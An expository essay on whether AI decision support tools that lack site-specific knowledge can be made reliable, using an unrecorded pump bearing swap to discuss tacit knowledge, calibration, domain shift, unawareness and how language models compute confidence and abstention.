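# Whether AI tools that lack local knowledge can be made reliable in organisations

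## What an AI tool in an organisation may not know

A decision support tool is software that recommends, predicts or diagnoses, and leaves the decision to a person or another system. Organisations use such tools to plan repairs, set stock levels, price insurance, read medical scans and answer questions about their own data. Some are predictive models, which turn a fixed set of measurements into a number or a category. Others use language models, which take in and produce text, and can also search files and query databases. The right advice often depends on local knowledge, meaning the facts, rules and definitions that apply to one site, team or case, written down or not. A tool that lacks some of this knowledge can still give advice that looks complete.

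Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI maintenance assistant, and vibration on a cooling-water pump has risen gradually for several days. The assistant matches the readings to earlier cases of under-greased bearings and gives the standard advice to regrease the bearing and keep the pump running. But two winters ago, a fitter replaced that bearing with a sealed one because the storeroom had run out of the usual type. Sealed bearings are greased when they are made and can't be regreased. Nobody recorded the swap in the maintenance system, so the assistant's advice is based on a bearing that is no longer in the pump.

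Here the assistant lacks a fact about one case. It could also lack a local rule or definition. For instance, this plant may class any pump that cools a reactor as critical, while the manufacturer's manual uses the word differently. It could lack a skill that nobody can put into words, such as an experienced worker's ability to tell by touching the casing that the pump won't last the week. And it could lack knowledge of what the organisation wants, such as whether the manager would rather ruin a bearing than stop the line before Friday's order ships. These gaps need different remedies. A fitter can type in a part number in a minute, but someone has to keep a rule up to date. The worker's skill may be impossible to write down, and the managers may disagree about whether to risk the bearing for Friday's order.

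### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

The best-known account of local knowledge comes from the economist Hayek's argument about economic planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) grants that a central planner might gather the best scientific knowledge by choosing good experts. But it argues that the planner could not gather knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock that could tide a firm over an interruption, or a ship with room in its hold. Statistics have to group items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the differences they leave out may matter for a specific decision. The same is true of any database. The plant's parts list, for example, records the pump's bearing under the same part number as every other bearing of its type.

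Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such knowledge should be left to the "man on the spot", but added that this man cannot see how his choice fits the wider system. In a market, prices provide the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without learning whether a new use has appeared or a source of supply has gone. Inside a plant, a scheduler cannot learn from a price that a fitter has swapped a bearing, so Hayek's description of the problem applies better there than his solution does.

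Hayek argued eighty years ago that this knowledge could not, by its nature, enter into statistics, by which he meant tables of figures. That claim now needs qualifying, because software can take in free text, photographs and recorded calls. But somebody still has to record each fact before it goes out of date, which is a real constraint if, as Hayek insisted, circumstances change from one day to the next. He also wrote of ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", which describes Friday's order rather well.

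A skill is harder to hand over, because the person who has it cannot fully explain it. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that he could ride a bicycle without being able to tell how he kept his balance. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he took as his starting point that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge, in this sense, is know-how that people use but cannot fully state.

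The sociologist Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on the shared life of a group. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers, claims that people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit but, "as far as we can foresee", not the third. His example of the collective kind is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but people still have to judge how much variation in a finished loaf is acceptable. Collins claimed only that small steps from present knowledge would not make collective knowledge explicit, not that it could never happen. Language models give some reason to doubt this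 claim, because developers train them on an enormous record of what groups write. But that record probably doesn't include one plant's shared sense of what counts as a tolerable leak.

The fitter's knowledge of the bearing is of the relational kind. He could easily state it, but he has no idea that a scheduling program depends on it. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences", where it never occurs to one person that another needs to be told. He also remarks that all three kinds feel alike to the person who lacks them, since in each case the way to learn is to spend time with someone who knows. An organisation that finds a gap in its tool's knowledge therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether five minutes of questions would fill it.

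### The broken leg

Someone who knows about the bearing can do better than the assistant on this pump. Whether people with local knowledge do better than tools in general is a separate question. The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of that debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, where he asked whether a statistical rule or an expert predicts better when both receive the same data and only a few outcomes are possible. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, each counted as 0 or 1, and added up the points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. The score's predictions of success were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of violation were right 51% of the time, compared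 with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. A 2000 review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons between rules and experts. Rules did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and experts did substantially better in fewer than 6%.

Meehl saw an exception when someone knows a relevant fact that the actuarial table leaves out. Suppose the table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly put the chance near zero.

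Recht explains why such exceptions hardly dent the totals. Give each prediction p a score S against the actual outcome y, and average over N cases:

S_avg = (1/N) × Σ S(p_i, y_i)

A rule has to give the same prediction for all cases with identical recorded data. The best prediction for each such group depends only on how often the outcome occurs within it, so if the future resembles the past, a rule based on counting past outcomes predicts best almost by definition. But such a rule must also give identical advice about two pumps with identical records, whatever the fitter did to one of them. The broken leg and the sealed bearing are both unobservables, factors that affect the outcome but are missing from the tool's inputs, though a person on site may know about them.

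Meehl compared rules with human judgement when both had the same data. That condition doesn't hold in the pump case, so the long record of rules doing better is not a reason for the fitter to keep quiet. Meehl also held that anyone who claims to notice exceptions should have those guesses scored in the same way. That seems fair, since a manager who finds an exception every week is probably mistaking ordinary cases for exceptions.

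### How information reaches a tool

To train a predictive model, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until they fit a set of past cases, the training data. The model's only other information is the inputs it receives for the case at hand, such as sensor readings and database fields. If the database has no field for a fact, or nobody filled the field in, the fact cannot influence the output. In a life insurance example from MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can’t Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*, an underwriting tool could not distinguish patients on chemotherapy from women with morning sickness, because doctors prescribe the same common anti-nausea drug to both. A tool today might distinguish them if it also read the doctor's notes, but it still could not do so from the drug's name alone.

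Training data also have gaps. Andrew Sloley, a process engineering columnist, argues in Chemical Processing's *Is AI Actually Ready for Process Troubleshooting?* that little data builds up on any one fault, because a plant in trouble has left its normal range and operators then change the settings or fix the equipment. He concludes that models are least reliable when plants most need them. This is one engineer's judgement, unsupported by measurements, but the reasoning holds wherever faults are rare.

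A language model is first trained on general text, which is unlikely to include one company's maintenance history. Local facts have to be added later, in the prompt (the text that a user or programmer supplies with a request) or by retrieval, in which software fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input. A common retrieval method converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers (embeddings), then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

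*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how many sources a company can need to connect to a tool to give it local knowledge. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling other software. OpenAI's staff use theirs to answer questions about some 70,000 datasets. Many of these are near-duplicates that differ in details such as whether they count logged-out users, so even "number of users" has a local definition. The engineers give the agent table structures, past queries, notes by experts, the program code that produces each table, internal documents and chat messages, and corrections saved from earlier conversations. It can also query the live data. When a user asked why use of one feature had dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun on 13 November. The post is good evidence of what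 a rich company can connect to a tool, but weak evidence of how often the answers are right, because it gives no accuracy figures and OpenAI sells the underlying models.

An AI tool can have all of these feeds and still lack local knowledge. The obvious record is sometimes misleading. In a test company that Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated for *Era by Eon*, the sales system lists "timing" as the reason for a lost deal, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) also warns that when developers write an organisation's rules separately into each agent's prompt or retrieval, the copies multiply and become inconsistent. Some knowledge is not written down at all. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies Polanyi's distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge to programming agents and argues that much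 of what makes a company's developers effective is tacit, so senior engineers have to supply the context by hand.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A gap does less harm if the tool can flag it. When the pump's vibration sensor goes offline, the assistant can report that it has no reading. The reading is a known unknown, meaning information the tool can identify as missing. The swapped bearing is an unknown unknown, because the tool gives no sign that it lacks this information. Whether a gap is known depends as much on the tool as on the missing fact. If the software has a compulsory field for bearing type and the field is blank for this pump, the bearing becomes a known unknown. If the software fills the field from the manufacturer's parts list, the bearing becomes an unknown unknown again.

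*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out four principles for AI systems. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its intended users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should reflect how the system really works, and the system should declare its "knowledge limits". Under the last principle, a system should identify cases it was not designed or approved to handle, and cases where its answers are unreliable, and withhold judgement in both. For example, a program that classifies birds should not give an answer for a picture of an apple, or for a bird so blurred that the program's confidence in the most likely answer falls below a threshold.

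The apple is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a tool and the cases it is now used on. The blur lowers the confidence score, the tool's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. In either situation, the tool can decline to answer (abstention) or pass the case to a person who may know more (escalation). The pump is ordinary and its readings are clean, and the assistant's confidence may be high. The principle as worded covers this case, since the answer is unreliable, but neither of the two routes that Phillips and colleagues describe would detect it.

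An AI tool can now also ask the user for missing information. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no explainable system could yet hold a two-way exchange in which it questioned the user, but language models can. The data agent that Xu and colleagues describe asks for clarification when a task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions omit something needed to do it correctly. If the user doesn't reply, the agent uses a default, such as the last seven or thirty days for a question about business growth that gives no dates. It also summarises its assumptions beside the answer, so a reader who checks them can see what was missing. But a tool needs some reason to ask, and nothing in the pump's data prompts the very useful question of whether the bearing is still the original one.

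### Four conditions of reliability

Accuracy alone is too thin a standard for a tool that may lack local facts. A decision support tool is reliable at a site when four conditions hold, each of which somebody can test:

1. The tool is right often enough at this site. Testers compare its outputs with outcomes on local cases, because a good record elsewhere may not survive a distribution shift. The site has to decide what "often enough" means; a wrong stock order costs less than a wrong dose.
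2. It signals when it lacks something. The signal may be a low confidence score, an abstention, a question or an escalation. Testers can remove a fact that the task requires and see whether any signal follows.
3. The signal separates good outputs from bad. Outputs that carry a warning should prove wrong more often than those that don't. This asks for more than calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove correct. A tool that attaches 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration, and its score gives no help in choosing which answers to check.
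4. People act on the signal correctly. They can fail through overreliance, which is accepting an output when it is wrong, or through a mistaken override, a decision to depart from a recommendation that was sound. Only observation of real users settles this one.

A tool can meet one condition in a way that makes it fail another. If the maintenance assistant added "check the bearing type" to every recommendation, it would meet the second condition in the sealed-bearing case. But it would fail the third, because the line would accompany good and bad advice alike, and after a month of pointless checks the fitters would probably stop reading it.

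## Why a well-calibrated tool can still miss a local fact

Calibration can be written as an equation. For every confidence level p that the tool reports,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

When a well-calibrated tool gives outputs a score of 90%, nine in ten of them should turn out right. Engineers can check this by comparing past scores with what happened, and it is reasonable to expect a maintenance assistant to meet this standard.

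But the equation describes only the average accuracy of outputs with the same score. The tool may be nearly always right about some of these outputs and usually wrong about others, and the equation still holds if the average is p.

### A thousand identical alerts

Suppose the maintenance assistant has raised an alert on each of 1,000 cooling-water pumps. The readings and recorded details are the same every time, and the assistant always advises keeping the pump running, with 90% confidence that it won't fail. 900 of the pumps still have their original bearings, but the other 100 have sealed ones that fitters put in without recording the change.

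| Bearing | Alerts | Fail if kept running | Stay safe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 20 | 880 | 98% |
| Sealed, unrecorded | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| All pumps | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 90% |

The assistant stated 90% confidence in its advice and was right 90% of the time, so it was perfectly calibrated. But its advice was right for only 20 of the 100 modified pumps. An auditor who compared its confidence scores with outcomes would find nothing wrong, and couldn't check the modified pumps separately because no record shows which ones they are.

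Suppose a failure costs 50 and an inspection costs 10, in whatever unit the plant uses, and an inspection always prevents the failure. Running every pump leads to 100 failures and costs 5,000, while inspecting every pump costs 10,000, so the assistant's advice to run them is the best available on the information it has. If it knew the bearing types, the plant could inspect the 100 modified pumps for 1,000 and run the rest, where 20 failures would cost another 1,000. That total of 2,000 saves 3,000, or 3 per alert. Asking a fitter about the bearing at every alert is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 3, including the fitter's time and any delay. This assumes that the fitters always know the answer. If they know about only half of the swaps, asking is worth 1.5 per alert.

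Uneven scores can also have other causes. Let X be the tool's inputs, S its score, and Y = 1 if the pump stays safe. *Beyond calibration* (2022) distinguishes the true probability given the inputs, Q = P(Y = 1 | X), from the calibrated score, C = P(Y = 1 | S), which is the average of Q over all cases with that score. People often mistake C for Q. Grouping loss is the error that comes from giving the same score to cases with different values of Q. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits it to Kull and Flach (2014). If the assistant gave 90% to both loud and quiet pumps, although the loud ones failed more often, a better model could remove that loss. But the 1,000 pumps here all have the same readings, so Q is 90% for every pump, the grouping loss is zero, and a better model of the same readings would give the same advice.

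### Identical inputs, identical outputs

The argument behind the pump example applies to any tool:

1. A tool computes its output from its inputs.
2. Two cases give the tool the same inputs.
3. So the tool gives both cases the same output, including the same confidence score and the same warning, if there is one.
4. The right decision differs between the two cases because of a fact that is missing from the inputs.
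5. So the tool's advice is wrong for at least one of them, and no other way of processing the same inputs would be right for both.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because language models often choose their words partly at random. But the random draw is unrelated to the bearing, so it can't tell the pumps apart either. The argument also applies to abstention rules and conformal prediction (a method that replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers), since they work from the same inputs.

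In practice, the second premise is the one to challenge, because the assistant might be able to tell the two pumps apart if it received the full vibration spectrum or the stock records. A sealed bearing might vibrate at a slightly different frequency, or the storeroom might have logged which part the fitter took. A plant should look for such evidence before it decides that the tool cannot learn a fact.

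Exactly identical inputs are rare when the input is an X-ray or a long sensor trace, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use a looser condition. They take a class F of predictive models and call a set of cases S α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When α is close to zero, no model in the class F separates good outcomes from bad very well within the set. If an expert's predictions still vary with the outcomes there, the expert is adding something those models lack. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple linear formula based on the expert's prediction Ŷ then has a lower mean squared error within the set than any model in F, by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

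In the pump example, a fitter who knows the bearings predicts 1 (safe) for every original bearing and 0 for every sealed one. The covariance between these predictions and the outcome is 0.88 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.07, and α is zero because the inputs are identical. The theorem guarantees an improvement of about 0.02. The actual improvement is larger, since a formula fitted to the fitter's predictions reduces the assistant's squared error from 0.09 to 0.036.

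An expert can add information to a model's predictions even when the model is more accurate overall. In one of the experiments that Alur and colleagues analyse, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But among photographs that the model scored similarly, people's guesses still helped to predict the outcome. They could see the whole photograph, which may have contained clues that the 33 features left out.

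Alur and colleagues' better-known test, on collapsed lungs, is weaker evidence about local knowledge than it may seem. Eight algorithms and three radiologists read 500 chest X-rays, with the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the algorithms and radiologists did about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6%), every algorithm reported a collapse, and one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those in this group who didn't have one, while missing 16% of those who did. The radiologists had seen only the X-rays, so they had no private facts about the patients. The gap came from how those eight algorithms read the images, and a better algorithm might close it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's extra signal can come from information outside the algorithms' inputs (X), from a rule outside the class of models considered (F), or from both.

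Their method also relies on a program to combine the expert's prediction with the tool's, but in most workplaces the person does this. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) study that arrangement in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*. In each of T rounds, a machine receives some data and makes a recommendation. A person who also has private information then chooses one of K actions, and both observe the reward. The machine has N₁ possible rules for turning data into recommendations, and the person has N₂ rules for acting on them. Regret is the reward they lose compared with the best pair of rules. If the two share all their information and know each other's rules, they can keep expected regret to at most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)). With private information, regret in the worst case is at least c√(TN₁) for some constant c, even if the person sticks to one rule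 and has only two actions.

The two expressions differ in how regret grows with the number of rules. If the person has one rule and the number available to the machine rises from 100 to 10,000, the first expression rises by about 40% and the second tenfold. The machine has no way to observe what the person would have done with other advice, so in the worst case it has to try its rules one at a time. Real problems may be much easier than the worst case, and Bordt and von Luxburg show that learning is efficient under some restrictions, such as a fixed rule for which cases the person decides. They also doubt that making every relevant fact an input is possible in many of the social settings where organisations now use machine learning, though for a pump, one more database field may well be enough.

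### Taking the tool to another plant

So far the assistant has been used on the same mix of pumps that it learned from. Suppose the company installs it at a second plant, where 400 pumps in every 1,000 have unrecorded sealed bearings. About 333 of 1,000 alerts would now end in failure if the pumps kept running. The readings look the same as before, so the assistant still reports a 90% chance that a pump is safe, when only two in three are. The assistant is now miscalibrated too, and inspecting every pump costs less than running them all.

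Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general result about such moves. Their learner receives cases with known outcomes from a source site, but only inputs from the target site. They examine three assumptions that might make this enough:

- the same input has the same chance of each outcome at both sites (covariate shift);
- the inputs at the two sites have similar distributions;
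- some single rule, from the class that the learner considers, has a low error at both sites.

Covariate shift plus either of the other two conditions is not enough to guarantee that a learner will do well on the target task. For any learning method and samples of any size, there is a target task on which the learner has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time.

The proof uses two target sites with the same inputs and opposite outcomes. The learner receives the same data whichever site is the target, and therefore produces the same rule. Its error rates at the two sites add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or higher. This is the identical-inputs argument applied to whole sites instead of single pumps. The construction meets the covariate shift assumption because the source cases sit at odd-numbered points along a line and the target cases at even-numbered points. No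 input occurs in both the source and the target, so their outcomes cannot conflict. The second plant is in a worse position because the same readings there carry a different chance of failure.

These theorems concern the worst case, and many tools transfer well. Earlier work by Ben-David and others showed that the second and third assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* also describes settings in which inputs from the target site reduce the number of known outcomes a learner needs from the source. But it isn't safe to rely on the inputs looking alike. Engineers often train neural networks to find features that have the same distribution at both sites. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which a network using such features has a low error at the source but still fails at the target.

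The impossibility results no longer apply once the learner has outcomes from the new site. About 20 of the first 60 alerts at the second plant would end in failure if the pumps kept running, compared with the 6 implied by the assistant's scores. The engineers would soon learn that something was wrong, although they couldn't tell from the count alone that it was the bearings.

### When context is worth having

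The pump example makes one missing fact matter enormously, and most facts about a pump don't matter at all. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, ask how much a person should expect to gain from an evaluator who can take individual circumstances into account. Each person in their model has n yes-or-no characteristics, and an unknown function f turns these into an outcome such as the severity of an illness. An algorithm sees a large, fixed set of characteristics for everybody. A human evaluator sees fewer, but can learn different ones about each person through conversation. The value of context is

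v = max U(H) − U(∅)

where U(H) is the person's payoff when the evaluator learns the set of extra characteristics H, U(∅) is the payoff when the evaluator learns none, and the maximum covers every set small enough for the evaluator to handle. This deliberately favours the human, because it assumes that the conversation always finds the best set.

The value of context can be large for a particular f. Suppose the outcome is c if the first two characteristics match and −c if they don't, and the evaluator already knows the first. Learning that the second matches moves the estimate from 0 to c. But Iakovlev and Liang prove that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of characteristics, n, grows, provided that nobody has any idea beforehand what role the extra characteristics play and that the outcome remains equally hard to predict. A larger n offers more sets of characteristics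 to choose from, which raises the value. It also leaves more characteristics unknown whichever set the evaluator is given, so each set moves the estimate less, and this second effect is larger. Under mild conditions, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer an algorithm given 90% of the characteristics to a person given 10%, with as few as 14 characteristics in total.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of ignorance, so it doesn't give managers a general reason to ignore local facts. Iakovlev and Liang show that it can fail when few characteristics matter and the evaluator can learn them all, or when people know the effect of one in advance. In their example, a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 disaster knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and so knows to mention it. Similarly, an engineer who knows that sealed bearings can't be regreased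 knows beforehand which fact to look for, so the theorem is less discouraging for the pump than it sounds. Iakovlev and Liang also leave aside cases in which the human evaluator has information that the algorithm can't get.

### Asking without knowing the answer

The tool itself might ask about the local fact. The identical-inputs argument shows that the assistant can't tell which pumps have sealed bearings, but it doesn't need to know that in order to ask. Fitters everywhere substitute parts, and the general text used to train language models contains many such cases. The assistant could use this general knowledge to ask which bearing is in the pump before it gives advice. It would have to ask about pumps with original bearings too, since it can't tell them apart from those with sealed ones. But the answer is a new input, so the argument's second premise no longer holds. The question also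 differs from a standing reminder to check the bearing, because the answer changes the advice for the pumps that need it.

This reply is largely right, and it shows that a tool need not already hold a local fact to deal with its absence. Benchmarks can measure how often language models do ask. But even a model that asks readily has to choose its questions, and that choice depends on local knowledge. Each modified pump that a question uncovers saves 30 on average, because an inspection costing 10 avoids an 80% chance of a failure costing 50. If a share q of the pumps have sealed bearings, and q is low enough that running remains the default, the question is worth 30q per alert. At 10% that is the 3 worked out above. At 1% it is 0.3, and asking probably costs more than it saves. General knowledge includes the fact that fitters swap bearings, but not how often they do so at this plant. An assistant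 that asked about bearings, seals, couplings, oil and alignment on every alert could easily cost more than an inspection. It could instead ask about a sample of pumps first, and keep only the questions whose answers turn out to matter.

Another difficulty is that some possibilities never come up at all. Economists usually model uncertainty with a state space, the set of all the ways the world might be. An event is a subset of these states, and an agent knows an event if it occurs in every state the agent considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether an agent in such a model could be unaware of something. One of their examples is a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid his planned driveway. He doesn't know that they forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

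Write K(E) for the states in which the agent knows event E, U(E) for those in which the agent is unaware of E, and ¬ for "not". Dekel and colleagues impose three axioms:

- U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of the specific event E.
- U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

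If an agent is unaware of E, then by the third axiom it is also unaware of U(E), and so by the first it doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E). But by the second axiom no agent ever knows U(E), so "the agent doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, and the agent doesn't know this. Standard models assume that agents know everything that is true in every state, so in these models no agent can be unaware of anything. A weaker assumption, that an agent who is aware of a statement knows the obvious tautologies about it, hardly helps, because an agent who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

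Dekel and colleagues wrote about economic agents, so their result applies to software only by analogy. The analogy is close for a predictive model with fixed inputs, whose "states" are the possible combinations of values in its fields. A model without a field for bearing type has no state in which the bearing is sealed, so it can't flag that possibility. Its 90% may still correctly allow for the failures that sealed bearings cause.

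The theorem doesn't extend to every agent. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds a more general state-space model that allows for real unawareness, and *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that the standard model can allow for it too if an assumption about tautologies is revised. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) objects that Dekel and colleagues impose their axioms in every state, including states that serve only to describe what the agent thinks possible. If the axioms need to hold only in states that represent real situations, a three-state model can avoid the result.

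Fritz and Lederman's distinction between attending to something and being able to conceive of it is more useful here. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory hasn't thought about the dog that did nothing in the night, but he understands at once when Holmes mentions it. A language model that recommends grease for a sealed bearing is probably in Gregory's position. It could explain what a sealed bearing is if a fitter asked, and a checklist in the prompt may be enough to prevent the mistake. A local practice that no outsider would guess is harder to handle. Nothing in the model's general knowledge would single out a night shift's habit of borrowing parts from the standby pump, for example.

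The tool could still ask an open question, such as "Has anything about this pump changed that the records might not show?" The 1998 result allows this, since Dekel and colleagues accept that an agent may know that it is unaware of something, as long as it doesn't know what. But the fitter then has to decide which of the many things he has done to the pump are worth mentioning. Collins's mismatched saliences apply here, and a fitter who thinks of a sealed bearing as an ordinary spare may honestly answer no.

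## How confidence, abstention and deferral are computed, and what they assume

Something the tool computes must trigger it to warn a fitter, ask him a question or hand him the case. The trigger is usually a confidence score that falls below a threshold. Engineers can compute this score in several ways, but each responds to only some kinds of missing knowledge. In the examples from here on, the maintenance assistant is a language model that receives each pump's readings and records as text.

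### Scores taken from the answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the simplest confidence score is an average of the probabilities of the tokens it chose. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, use this version for n tokens:

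score = exp((1/n) × Σ log p_i)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 score about 0.71. The score drops when the training text supports several continuations about equally. If the assistant is asked for the torque setting of an obscure coupling, it may spread its probability over several numbers, and the low score is a useful warning. But the score also drops when the same advice can be worded in many ways, and it stays high when one wrong answer dominates. Most writing about pumps with these readings recommends grease, so "regrease" would probably score well even if the bearing is sealed.

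Token probabilities are harder to use with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each multiple-choice question from three Qwen3 models and took the probability of the final answer letter as the confidence. On a set of commonsense questions, between 97.6% and 99.9% of the samples gave the final letter a probability above 0.99, whether it was right or wrong. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer, the models switched to that answer in 92% to 99% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer. If the assistant's reasoning starts from the wrong bearing, its final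 answer will still look certain. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and bigger ones may behave differently.

Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works even with commercial services that hide token probabilities. In principle, stated confidence can reflect more than the choice of words, such as a warning in the prompt that fitters at this plant often swap parts, but it is often too high. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on questions from medical entrance exams. For Llama-3-8B, confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer options differed from actual accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, and stated confidence by 28. Asking five times and combining the replies reduced the gap to 20.

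Another signal is agreement among repeated samples. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how often each claim recurs. This works well for catching invented details, because they seldom match from one sample to the next. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for and got three different wrong expansions. A plant's own abbreviations pose the same problem, and a few repeated samples would probably expose it. They wouldn't expose the wrong advice about the bearing, because every sample would recommend grease.

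### Signals from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers run the model on thousands of questions with known answers, then train the probe to predict from the activations whether each answer was right. In a 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question before they tried. The estimates rose when the prompt contained a relevant document, which is encouraging for tools that use retrieval. The estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

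Interpretability researchers have since found part of the mechanism behind such signals. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some features were active for films, cities, songs and sports players that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for those it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model refuse questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" ones made it invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

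Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan suppresses the refusal, while one about Michael Batkin, an invented name, leaves it in place. The mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but has little information about it. This apparently happened when the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he didn't write.

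A maintenance assistant could easily make this mistake. The model may recognise the pump's manufacturer as readily as Karpathy's name without knowing anything about the particular pump in the plant. A probe trained on general questions would have much the same weakness, because the assistant can answer the general question of how to treat an under-greased bearing. Engineers could instead train a probe on the plant's own alerts and outcomes, but it would still give the same score to two pumps with identical records.

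Detectors for unusual inputs check whether a case resembles earlier ones, without using the model's answer. A simple detector stores the normal range of each sensor and flags any reading outside it. More elaborate ones measure how far the model's activations for the new case are from those for the training cases. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats distribution shift and uncertainty as separate topics, which makes sense because a model can be confident about a case unlike any it was trained on. A detector for unusual inputs could catch a broken sensor, a new type of pump or a temperature that the plant has never recorded. It would also flag harmless changes, such as a new format for the maintenance log, but it would miss the pump with the swapped bearing.

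### Measuring and correcting the scores

Engineers usually summarise how far a score departs from calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average confidence_b|

Suppose the assistant has made 1,000 recommendations at three levels of confidence:

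| Confidence | Recommendations | Share correct | Gap in points | Confidence after scaling | Gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100 | 60% | 5 | 58% | 2 |
| 85% | 300 | 75% | 10 | 70% | 5 |
| 97% | 600 | 82% | 15 | 85% | 3 |

The original ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 12.5 points. The last two columns show the effect of temperature scaling, a common form of post-hoc recalibration, which corrects the scores after training without changing the model. A model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, τ, before the conversion. Engineers choose τ to fit past cases with known outcomes, and a τ above 1 lowers the confidence. In this example, with two options and a τ of 2, the ECE falls to 3.5 points.

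The order of the recommendations hasn't changed, however. Those at 97% are now at 85%, but they are still at the top, so a fitter with time to check 100 would choose the same 100 as before. Abbasli and colleagues found this with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Platt scaling, a similar correction, reduced the ECE from 4.6 to 1.3 points, but the average error rate among accepted answers, taken over all possible thresholds, stayed at 52.3%. Recalibration therefore helps a plant decide where to set the threshold, but doesn't help it separate good advice from bad.

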